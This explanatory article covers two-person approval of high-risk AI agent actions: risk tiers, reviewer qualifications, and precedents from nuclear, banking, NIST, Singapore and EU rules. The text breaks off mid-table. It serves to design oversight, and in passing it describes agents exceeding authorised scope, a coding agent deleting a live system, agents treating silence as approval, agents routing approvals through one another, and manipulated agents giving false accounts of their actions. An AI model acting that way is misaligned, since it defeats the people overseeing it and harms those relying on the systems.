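# Second-controller approval for high-risk AI agent actions: qualified reviewers and break-glass overrides

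## What second-controller approval is

Second-controller approval is a rule that an AI agent may take certain high-risk actions only after a second person, independent of the person running the agent, has approved them. An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that uses tools, such as databases, payment services or command lines, to carry out tasks. Typical candidates for the rule are large payments and deletions in live systems. Nuclear weapons units and banks used versions of it well before AI agents existed.

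In an invented example, an operations agent at a payments company is working on a failing service at 02:17. It proposes restarting the service, which is reversible because the company would be roughly where it was if the restart didn't help. It also proposes deleting a stuck queue of 3,100 unprocessed payments, which is irreversible. According to the agent's explanation, the queue contains only duplicates of payments that have already gone through. The on-call engineer, who has been awake for ten minutes, reads this and approves both actions. A colleague must now decide whether to approve them too.

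An *action* is one concrete operation that the agent asks a tool to perform, with all its details (target, amount, recipient). For example, "delete this queue with its 3,100 entries" is an action, but "clean up the backlog" is too vague to be one. The *first controller*, here the on-call engineer, is the person who gave the agent its task or supervises it, and who may already have agreed to the action. The *second controller* is a different person whose approval the company requires before the action goes ahead.

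### What one approval leaves uncovered

The engineer's agreement is useful because someone who knows the system will notice if the agent has picked the wrong service. But the engineer can also share the agent's mistake. If a few hundred of the 3,100 payments are not duplicates, the engineer won't catch the error, because they know nothing about the queue beyond the agent's explanation.

Amazon described such a case in March 2026, after the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026). A colleague who knew the wiki was out of date could have stopped the engineer, but one who checked the advice against the same page would probably have agreed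 with it.

The engineer may also have good information and not use it. When payments are failing in the middle of the night, approving the request is the quickest way to go back to sleep. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft for comment, warns that staff who see controls as an addition to their daily work may skip them when time is short.

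Or the engineer may be acting in bad faith. An engineer who has diverted payments and wants to destroy the evidence could steer the agent towards the deletion and then approve it. The log would show a request from the agent and an approval from a human, even though one person made the whole decision.

A second controller helps with any of this only to the extent that they know something the engineer does not, or are free of the pressure or motive the engineer has.

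### User confirmation, one-human and two-human designs

"Human approval" can mean different arrangements. In the simplest, an agent stops and displays its next step, and the user who gave it the task clicks allow or deny. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reviews such run-time prompts, lists this allow-or-deny choice as the minimal interface, with ChatGPT Actions as one example. The strongest published result in the review comes from RTBAS, which adjusts its prompts to the estimated risk and prevented all targeted attacks with a 2% loss of utility. These prompts protect the user from the agent and from outsiders who manipulate it, but they don't protect the company from the user.

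In a *one-human design*, the agent counts as the requester and a single person as the approver. Only one person has to agree, so one careless or corrupt approver is enough for the action to go ahead, although the separate log entries for requester and approver make this look like a division of labour. If the approver also set the task, the design amounts to user confirmation with better records. An approver who did not set the task is better, because that person has less of a stake in it.

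In a *two-human design*, two different people must agree before the agent's action goes ahead. GitHub documents a rule of this type for its coding agent, Copilot, which submits its work as a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project). According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, a user's own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count and another reviewer must approve it. In an earlier wording, GitHub specified that the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count.

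The rule does not require that person to read the change, so in a lazy team the other reviewer may be the only one who has looked at it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that projects can let Copilot's code review submit an approval that counts. With that setting on, no one can tell from the number of approvals alone how many people agreed.

For the payments company, the arrangements can stop the following failures:

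| Failure | Engineer confirms own agent's action | One-human design | Two-human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes something plainly wrong | Yes, if the engineer notices | Yes, if the approver notices | Yes, if either person notices |
| The engineer shares the agent's mistake | No | Only if the approver is someone else | Yes, if the second controller has other information |
| The engineer agrees under pressure | No | Only if the approver is someone else | Yes, unless the second controller is under the same pressure |
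| The engineer acts in bad faith | No | Only if the approver is someone else | Yes, unless the two collude |
| The final approver is careless or corrupt | No | No | Yes, if the engineer refuses |

### Where the rule comes from

The US Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. Its purpose, according to the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), is to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. That covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, and both must be able to detect a wrong step promptly.

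A unit must report a violation whenever a lone person in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with the weapon, even if nothing happened. By that standard, the payments company has a problem if the engineer could delete the queue alone, whether or not anyone does.

In banking, maker-checker means that one employee, the maker, enters a transaction and another, the checker, confirms it. "Four eyes" is a looser name for the same family of controls. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* lists segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under it. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* distinguishes review and signature by a second independent person, as in a credit decision, from the more stringent *dual control*, where two people must be present at the same time. Second-controller approval is closer to the signature, because the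 colleague can approve from another city, a few minutes after the engineer.

Supervisors pressed for these controls because banks had lost money without them. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision wrote that when supervisors review major losses caused by poor internal controls, they typically find that inadequate segregation of duties is one of the major causes. Someone who runs both the front and back office of a trading operation can manipulate the figures and conceal losses. The committee also saw serious problems where one person both approves a disbursement of funds and carries it out. An agent that makes payments with approval only from the person directing it comes close to that situation.

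All these rules apply *separation of duties*, which means dividing a task so that nobody can start and complete a sensitive operation alone. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out this principle for computer systems in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Under control AC-5, organisations identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access rights to match. Control AC-3(2), on dual authorization, is closer to second-controller approval. The organisation selects commands or other actions, and the mechanism executes them only after two authorised individuals approve. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The catalogue also has a dual-authorization control for deleting or destroying backups.

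On a plain reading, an agent and one engineer do not satisfy AC-3(2). The agent fits fairly well into NIST's category of "processes acting on behalf of users", which are among the subjects whose access a system controls, but a process acting on the engineer's behalf is not a second individual. AC-5 leaves more room because it refers to dividing functions among different "individuals or roles", and a company might argue that its agent holds its own role. That argument looks weak wherever the engineer can tell the agent what to request.

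### What changes when the requester is software

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a study of an architecture for agents that act on an operating system, cautions that separation of duties does not automatically carry over to agents. It cites an industry analysis that says the principle breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. Requiring a human approver prevents this, but an agent is still a different kind of requester from a bank clerk.

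An agent can file far more sensitive requests than a clerk, who might file a handful in a shift. If an agent files 90 in a night and each takes two minutes to read properly, the second controller spends three hours reading (these figures are also invented). Designers of user prompts already respond to high volume by asking less often. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatically approves operations inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and prompts the user only when an operation would cross its boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

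The agent's speed can also make the facts in a request out of date before the colleague opens it. By then, the agent may have retried the service or changed what is in the queue.

Human requesters who are unsure often show it by writing a vague ticket or calling to talk it through. An agent can write a fluent, complete justification for a wrong deletion as easily as for a right one, so the second controller learns little from how convincing the explanation is and has to look at the queue.

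Agents also often work with a person's permissions. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system suffered a 13-hour outage after Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, started deleting and recreating it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* attributes this part of the account to employees.

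Amazon disputes the story and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any tool. It says the damage was limited to one service in one of its 39 regions. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. That request presumably goes to the engineer running the tool, which makes it user confirmation. Amazon says the safeguards it added afterwards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In 2026 several developers reported that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

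### The request, the approval and the exceptions

The second controller reviews an *approval request*, a record of the exact action, the reason for it and its effects. For the deletion, the request would identify the queue, give the number of payments in it, include the claim that they are duplicates, and state that the deletion is permanent.

*Binding* is the technical link that makes an approval valid for only one exact action. Without it, the colleague's approval of one deletion could be used for a different queue, or for the same queue after 500 new payments have arrived. In the architecture that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* examines, an approval is a credential tied to the exact bytes that will run, and the system can use it only once. GitHub similarly dismisses an approval of code if someone pushes new commits afterward.

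*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states that human approval is an effective control only if rejected work stops and authorised work completes. Engineers quickly complain when approved work hangs, but a rejected deletion that runs anyway may go unnoticed until customers report missing money.

An approval system *fails closed* if it leaves an action unexecuted when no valid approval arrives. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for agents, lists the opposite behaviour as a failure: an agent reaches a high-impact decision that needs human approval and treats delay, silence or operational pressure as sufficient authorisation. The drawback of failing closed is that if the colleague at the payments company does not answer, the queue stays stuck and any real payments in it stay unpaid.

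A *break-glass override* is an exceptional, recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed without the required second approval. The U.S. Air Force permits deviations even from the nuclear rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, but it does not count war plan exercises as emergencies.

To adopt second-controller approval, an organisation first chooses which actions it covers and who is qualified to judge them. It then makes the second review independent, runs the approvals and tests whether reviewers catch errors. After that, it decides what happens when no second controller answers, when a break-glass override is justified, and how staff record and review overrides.

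## Choosing which agent actions need a second controller

An operations agent may take thousands of actions in a night, most of them harmless, such as reading a log. A company therefore sorts the agent's possible actions in advance into four tiers: automatic execution, one approval, two approvals and prohibition. The two-approval tier should be small, because every request in it takes two people's time and delays the work.

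### Listing and scoring the actions

The list of actions that need a second controller should start from the agent's tools and permissions rather than its assigned task. An agent deployed to restart services can also delete queues if its credentials allow that. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise defines an agent's "action-space" by its tools and its permissions on them.

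One tool often needs several entries, because the company splits an entry wherever the details of an action change the harm it could do. For example, a payment tool can send $40 or $400,000, and deleting a full queue can do more harm than deleting an empty one. Listing every action is impractical for agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, because they can do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could. The company has to restrict such an agent's permissions first, for instance by giving it an account that can't reach the payment system, and then list the actions it can still take.

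It then scores each entry on four points:

- Severity: how much harm a wrong action would do, in money, lost service or injury. The score should reflect the worst credible case, not the usual one.
- Reversibility: whether staff can put things back, and how fast. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations downstream, such as a contract or a sale.
- Reach: how many customers, accounts or systems a single action touches.
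- Departure from normal behaviour: how far the action lies from what this agent usually does. One of IMDA's examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median.

People can score an action's severity, reversibility and reach in advance, but only software can score how unusual it is for that agent, by comparing each action with the agent's record at the time. A new agent has no record, so the company can start it with few permissions and add more as the record grows.

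Adding the four scores together is a mistake, because a low score for reach would offset a high one for severity, and an irreversible transfer of $2 million to one account would look moderate. Fixed rules work better. The payments company might use these, which are invented:

| Tier | An action belongs here if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | A mistake would be cheap, easy to undo and limited to one system | Reading a log |
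| One approval | It fits none of the other tiers | Restarting a live service |
| Two approvals | Staff could not undo a mistake, and it would be expensive or affect many customers | Deleting unprocessed payments |
| Prohibition | A mistake could ruin the company, or the action would weaken the controls themselves | Changing the list of approvers |

An unusual action moves up one tier, but no further than two approvals, because being unusual is not a reason to forbid it. The law already requires a second person for some actions. For example, an EU rule requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications.

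The team that runs the agent should not have final say over the scores, because approval delays give it a reason to score actions too low. The software has to determine the tier from the tool call itself rather than the agent's description, since a deletion labelled "routine clean-up" could otherwise avoid review. IMDA recommends denying unlisted actions by default. It also prefers access controls to written instructions, so the surest way to prohibit an action is to remove the agent's access to the tool.

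### How Singapore's frameworks sort actions

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It suggests requiring human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
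- outlier or atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's scope of work
- checkpoints that users define for themselves, such as purchases above an amount they choose

The checkpoints don't specify how many people must approve an action. Irreversibility alone would be too broad a criterion for requiring a second controller, since an agent that answers customers would need two people to approve every email. User-defined checkpoints add to the organisation's own and should not replace them, because a second approval would offer no protection against an on-call engineer who could switch it off.

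IMDA also reports how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, divided up the work of an agent that now handles all its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. For about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, the agent acts once the user confirms, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as fixes to how two systems exchange data, need a qualified engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which are production deployments, security changes and permission changes.

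Any sorting of agent actions should include Dayos's question about whether review is realistic. If nobody could judge an action in the time available, an approval tier only creates paperwork, and the company should either limit the action tightly and automate it or forbid it. The treatment of access requests is more doubtful, because staff can withdraw access in a minute but can't undo someone having read a file. The percentages count tickets, so another company can't use them to work out how much of its risk lies in the top 10%.

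Dayos has no two-approval tier. Its next tier above one engineer's approval is prohibition, which is safer where a company can do without the agent for those actions. The payments company wants its agent to work on live systems at night, and for some of that work it must either require two approvals or do without the agent. Dayos says it will reconsider parts of its prohibited tier as safeguards improve.

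On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) together with banks and technology companies. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the software first verifies which registered agent made the request. It then checks the proposed action against the institution's rules, selects one of four outcomes (deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe) and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

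SAFR's "escalate" outcome sends the action to a human but does not distinguish one approver from two, so a bank that adopts SAFR still has to decide which actions need a second approver. "Observe" lets the action proceed while flagging it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. It is therefore a form of automatic execution and no substitute for approval where the harm is permanent.

Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that SAFR uses to choose the outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Regulatory sensitivity is a useful addition to the four scores for any company whose licence can be revoked. Boksic writes on the blog of Treblle, which sells software traffic monitoring, so he has an interest in arguing that a company can't detect anomalies without a baseline of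 normal traffic, but he is right. He also reports the white paper's warning that an attacker who manipulates an agent could make it submit a false but consistent account of what it did, which is another reason not to use the agent's account when sorting actions.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and that it does not anticipate either. MAS has continued to work on it and has released an open-source reference implementation, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026). MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, says in The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that an agent with more discretion and impact needs stronger controls.

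### When a second review is worth its cost

The payments company's rules use the word "expensive", and a simple calculation helps to put a figure on it. It needs four quantities:

- q, the chance that an action is harmful even though it has passed the first check
- d, the second controller's *catch rate*, meaning the share of harmful actions that they refuse
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
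- c, the cost of a second review, including the delay and the sound actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses

Without a second review, the company loses q × L per action on average. With one, only the harmful actions that the reviewer misses go ahead, so the average loss falls to q × (1 − d) × L, but the company pays c every time. The saving is the difference between the two losses, q × d × L. A second review pays when

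q × d × L > c

Suppose that one action in 500 is harmful (q = 0.002), that the second controller catches 60% of those (d = 0.6), and that a review costs $50, made up of $15 for the reviewer's time, $25 for the delay and $10 for wrong refusals. All these figures are invented. If a mistake would cost $200,000, a review saves 0.002 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $240 on average, so the company should require one. For a refund where a mistake would cost $5,000, a review saves only $6 on average, so the company should not require one. A review breaks even when a mistake would cost about $41,700.

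The catch rate, d, applies only to errors that the first controller missed, and those are probably harder to spot than most. If the colleague reads the same explanation as the engineer and knows nothing else, d might be 0.1. The review would then save $40 on the $200,000 action, which would no longer cover its cost.

The least certain number is q. If the company reviews 500 past actions of one type and finds one harmful, it gets the estimate of 0.002, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. For the $200,000 action, the saving could be anywhere from $6 to about $1,300. Finding no harmful actions among the 500 would not settle much either, because that would happen 37% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 500. To estimate q within about a factor of two, the company would need about ten harmful cases, or 5,000 actions at this rate, and it would have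 to have noticed the harm in each case.

Even a good estimate goes out of date when the company changes the model behind the agent or connects a new tool. IMDA lists conditions that make errors more likely, including greater autonomy, more complex tasks and exposure to outside systems, but doesn't quantify their effects. Attackers make things worse by targeting the actions with the largest L.

It often helps to calculate the break-even value of q, the rate of harmful actions above which a review is worth its cost. That rate is about 1 in 2,400 for the $200,000 action and 1 in 60 for the $5,000 refund. Few companies could show that their agent's rate is below 1 in 2,400, so the large action gets a review. The refund does not, because even the top of the interval for q, 1 in 90, is below 1 in 60.

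Averages are a poor guide to very large losses, partly because past incidents rarely include the worst one. Suppose 99 wrong deletions in 100 cost $1,000 and the other costs $5 million. The true average is about $51,000, enough to justify a review on the figures above. But a company that has had 20 such incidents has an 82% chance of never having had a $5 million loss. In that case, its records would show an average of $1,000, and it would conclude that a review saves $1.20.

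Even a correct average can be misleading. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of costing $30 million, at a company with $10 million in reserves. The test gives a saving of $18, less than the $50 cost of a review. But the company couldn't offset that loss with a million successes, because it would be bankrupt. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though the premium is higher than their average loss. The test also leaves out losses to other people, such as customers whose wages don't arrive, unless the company includes them in L.

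So the company should set a ceiling on the losses it could absorb, and use the test only for losses below it. Above the ceiling, even two approvals may be too weak, because a second controller who catches 60% of harmful actions still lets 40% through. Forbidding the action or limiting the damage it can do is better than relying on a second controller.

### Small actions that add up, and tiers that catch too much

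A threshold applied to each refund separately can miss large total losses. Under the test, a $5,000 refund doesn't need a second approval, and a company might reasonably require one only above that amount. But an agent that has misread the refund policy will misread it every time, and forty wrong refunds of $5,000 cost $200,000 without any of them reaching a second controller. This can happen without anyone trying to avoid the threshold, though an engineer acting in bad faith could also avoid review by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

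The remedy is a cumulative limit, which caps the total across actions over a period. With a limit of $25,000 a night, the sixth refund would go to the second controller, who should also see the previous five. The limit has to cover all the company's agents together, or eight agents could issue five refunds each. For deletions, it should count records rather than commands.

IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits how much its payroll agent can transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks any that fall outside it. The ceiling would not catch a payment of the right size to the wrong person, so the system needs other checks for that.

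A rate limit caps the number of actions in a short time, such as three refunds in ten minutes. It gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong before the agent has finished. The company also needs a cumulative limit, because a slow error could stay under the rate limit for months. Without the rate limit, the agent could use up the whole cumulative allowance in seconds.

A company can also send too much to the second controller, for example by putting every database write in the top tier after a bad incident. IMDA warns that constant approval requests give people alert fatigue and lead them to trust the system too much, a problem that companies can measure by testing reviewers. A company can miss this danger if it applies the break-even test to one type of action at a time. Each extra type may look worth its $50, but together they make the reviewer less careful, which lowers the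 catch rate for the $200,000 deletion as well.

Before turning the rules on, the company can apply them to last month's log and count how many requests would have needed a second controller's approval. If there are too many, it should narrow the rules, for example from "any database write" to "any write that changes more than 100 customer records".

Tencent reduces the number of prompts in CodeBuddy, its coding agent, by letting some approvals last. IMDA reports that reading files needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again if a familiar command includes a suspicious addition. Standing approvals make sense for one user and routine work, but in the two-approval tier each approval should cover one exact action.

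### The restart and the deletion

At 02:17, the agent at the payments company submits both of its proposals in one request. The software has to separate them because they belong in different tiers.

The service is already failing, so an unnecessary restart would cost a few more minutes of disruption. Staff can undo it, it touches one service, and the agent has restarted that service 30 times this year. One thing could change the score: if the restarted service began to pay out the stuck queue, a reversible action would set off irreversible ones. Here the queue stays paused after a restart. The restart needs one approval, which the engineer has given, so it goes ahead at once. If a mistake would cost $5,000, a second review would save $6 on average, while ten minutes of waiting at $300 a minute would cost $3,000. (The new details in this example are invented, like the old ones.)

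The deletion is irreversible, and the agent has never before deleted a queue that wasn't empty. The company estimates that wrongly deleting the 3,100 payments would cost $200,000 in compensation and staff time. The action therefore needs two approvals. The average risk of 1 in 500 is probably too low for this deletion, since it comes from more routine ones. Waiting does less harm here than it does for the restart, because the payments are already stuck.

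The company could have avoided the need for a second approval by giving the agent a tool that moves a queue into storage for 30 days instead of deleting it. The company could then reverse a mistake, and the engineer's approval would be enough. The agent doesn't have that tool tonight, so the colleague must also approve the deletion before it can proceed.

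## Who is qualified to be a second controller

A person is qualified to be the second controller for a type of action if they can recognise a harmful request of that type and are free to refuse it. Job titles are weak evidence of either. The head of engineering at the payments company may never have looked at a payment queue. A junior analyst who matches payments all day might spot a false duplicate within minutes but not dare to refuse an engineer's request.

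### What a reviewer needs, and how to check it

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions under which a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or the outcome. They need *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it. They need *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action, follow through and stay focused on the task. They also need *fitting intentions*, which means they want to reduce the risk.

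According to the paper, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By that reasoning, a company can't fairly blame a reviewer for a bad approval if it gave them no way to inspect the queue.

The four conditions come from argument rather than experiment. The paper also reports mixed evidence on whether people catch automated errors, and inconsistent benefits from training them to do so. A training certificate is therefore not enough, and the company should check each qualification directly. For a second controller, there are six:

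- Knowledge of the domain: the reviewer knows what a correct payment or deletion looks like. IMDA gives the counterexample of people who have agents write software for them but can't judge whether the code is robust. The company can check this with planted cases, which are deliberately faulty requests that it has made harmless.
- Knowledge of the affected system: the reviewer knows what depends on it and what staff can restore. To check, the company can pick a past change and ask the candidate what else it affected.
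- Knowledge of the agent's typical errors: IMDA mentions inconsistent reasoning and reliance on outdated policies. It also warns that the reasoning an agent writes out may not faithfully explain its actions. Planted cases based on the agent's own past mistakes show whether a reviewer knows them.
- Authority to refuse without penalty: the best evidence is what happened after the last few refusals. If a manager overruled most of them, or the reviewers had to justify themselves at the next team meeting, the authority exists only on paper.
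- Access to evidence: the reviewer can open the queue and the payment ledger without asking anyone. The company can time them doing it, preferably at night.
- Time and fitness to decide: the roster shows how long someone has been awake and what else they are responsible for during the shift.

IMDA reports that X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches users about its agents' typical errors, such as misreading unusual career paths or judging candidates about whom there is little data. The payments company could do the same by giving reviewers a one-page list of its operations agent's past mistakes, which would help them more than a general course on AI.

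The authority to block an action is the easiest qualification to fake. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system, as with a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores their interventions by default. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This finding concerns participants' perceptions, not how many errors they caught. Still, reviewers who expect a refusal to change nothing have little reason to check the records.

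Intentions are harder to check than knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. The payments company could take a modest step in this direction by making reviews part of someone's job and setting aside time for them. It can also exclude people with an obvious stake in the action.

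### Competence in the nuclear rule

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets out a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Both people must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task at hand, and must know the safety and security requirements that apply to it. Someone who is competent at one task therefore doesn't automatically qualify for another.

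The military departments certify people through training, an evaluation of individual technical proficiency and a separate programme that assesses their reliability. The U.S. Air Force also requires team members to be designated for the task and to act immediately to stop an incorrect procedure. Its list of team requirements doesn't include rank.

Two other Air Force rules would work well in a company. Two people who hold only interim certification under the reliability programme may not form a team, so every team has at least one fully certified member. Someone who doesn't qualify for a team may enter the zone to do a specific job if a qualified team escorts them. Similarly, an expert who hasn't qualified as a second controller could answer questions about a request but not approve or reject it.

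The comparison with nuclear weapons crews is limited because those crews follow explicit written procedures, and an observer can check each step against the manual. No manual specifies whether an agent should delete a particular queue at a given time, so the second controller has to judge whether the action is right, which is harder than noticing a departure from written procedure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

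Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act contains a two-person rule, but it covers only high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

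Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system. The rule is therefore close to a two-human design that counts the first controller as one of the two.

The requirement for two people does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

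The rule does not apply yet either. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. The new date for the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric ones, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 26(2) applies more broadly, to high-risk systems in general. According to the website Agent Liability EU, it requires *deployers*, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer can meet this requirement with one person. The postponement also applies to Article 26, which is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. For high-risk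 AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The payments company can borrow from Articles 14(5) and 26(2) even if neither applies. Article 14(5) can't apply to the company's deletion, which doesn't involve identifying anyone. Article 26(2) would apply only if the agent counted as a high-risk system, which seems unlikely for one that restarts services and clears queues.

"Support" is the most useful term to borrow from the Act. A trained reviewer with full authority achieves little in the middle of the night without access to the ledger. The Act is also more explicit about authority than the nuclear rule, where a duty to intervene has a similar effect.

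The nuclear standard is better on competence. A company can produce a job description and a course record to show that its reviewer has competence and training, but neither shows that the reviewer would notice a wrong deletion. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for the Act's oversight requirements, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist is adequate for access rights and rosters, but the company needs an experiment, even a small one, to test whether the reviewer can detect errors.

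### Amazon and the choice between peers and senior engineers

Amazon's outages in 2025 and 2026 raised the question of who should review work done with AI tools. The facts are in dispute, and Amazon objected to both Financial Times reports that made the cases public.

The Kiro outage of December 2025 hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a region in mainland China. GeekWire relays the newspaper's account, which was based on information from four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

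Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role, which it explained in The Stack gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement was partly about which division it belonged to.

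Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an aggregator's copy of a press report, suggests that the change went ahead without the second approval it normally needed because a human error had made the operator's permissions, which Kiro shared, too broad. If that is accurate, Amazon already had a two-human design and a configuration mistake bypassed it. A better-qualified reviewer could not have helped, because no reviewer saw the change.

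Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Stack pointed out that the company didn't explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

The second report came in March 2026, after four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account of an internal email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need engineers more senior than themselves to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as a new requirement on top of ordinary code review.

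Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such a sign-off, and said in its own post that reports of new approval requirements were false. It blamed the damage in the incident with the outdated wiki on systems that had let a user error spread further than it should have.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. This suggests that some kind of tightening was planned, but it could equally have meant senior review, slower releases or more automated tests. Perhaps the senior sign-off appeared in an email and never became a rule. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the senior reviews as fact and recommends the same for changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. Amazon has confirmed the peer review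 but not the senior sign-off, so companies should not copy the sign-off on the assumption that Amazon tried it and found that it worked.

In the wiki incident, an engineer of any grade who had worked on that system the month before might well have known that the page was out of date, while a senior engineer from another department probably would not have. There is still a reasonable case for senior reviewers, because they have seen more things go wrong and are harder for a junior engineer in a hurry to persuade.

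The December outage supports the same conclusion. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a critical commentary, describes the change as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building cloud systems from templates. A reviewer would have needed to know that this kind of replacement begins with a deletion and what would be unavailable until it finished, which many mid-level engineers know about their own systems.

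Senior reviewers are also scarce. In a hypothetical team, 30 junior and mid-level engineers each make four AI-assisted changes a day, and three senior engineers review them all. Each senior engineer gets 40 reviews a day, which take six hours and forty minutes at ten minutes each. They would either stop doing their other work or start skimming the changes.

The company should require second controllers to demonstrate competence and should give them authority separately, through a written rule that nobody in the request's chain of command can overrule a refusal. Seniority is a poor substitute for knowing the system, but it is a sensible additional requirement when the decision commits the company to something, such as a payment above a certain limit.

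### Role profiles for four kinds of action

The right reviewer depends on the action. These profiles are suggestions for a company the size of the payments company, and they apply only to people who have also passed a test for the type of action they would review.

| Action | Suitable role | Required knowledge | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, including deleting unpaid ones | Payment operations or treasury specialist | Usual amounts and recipients, how to confirm a payment with the bank, what real duplicates look like | Anyone who set up the recipient's account details or gains from the payment |
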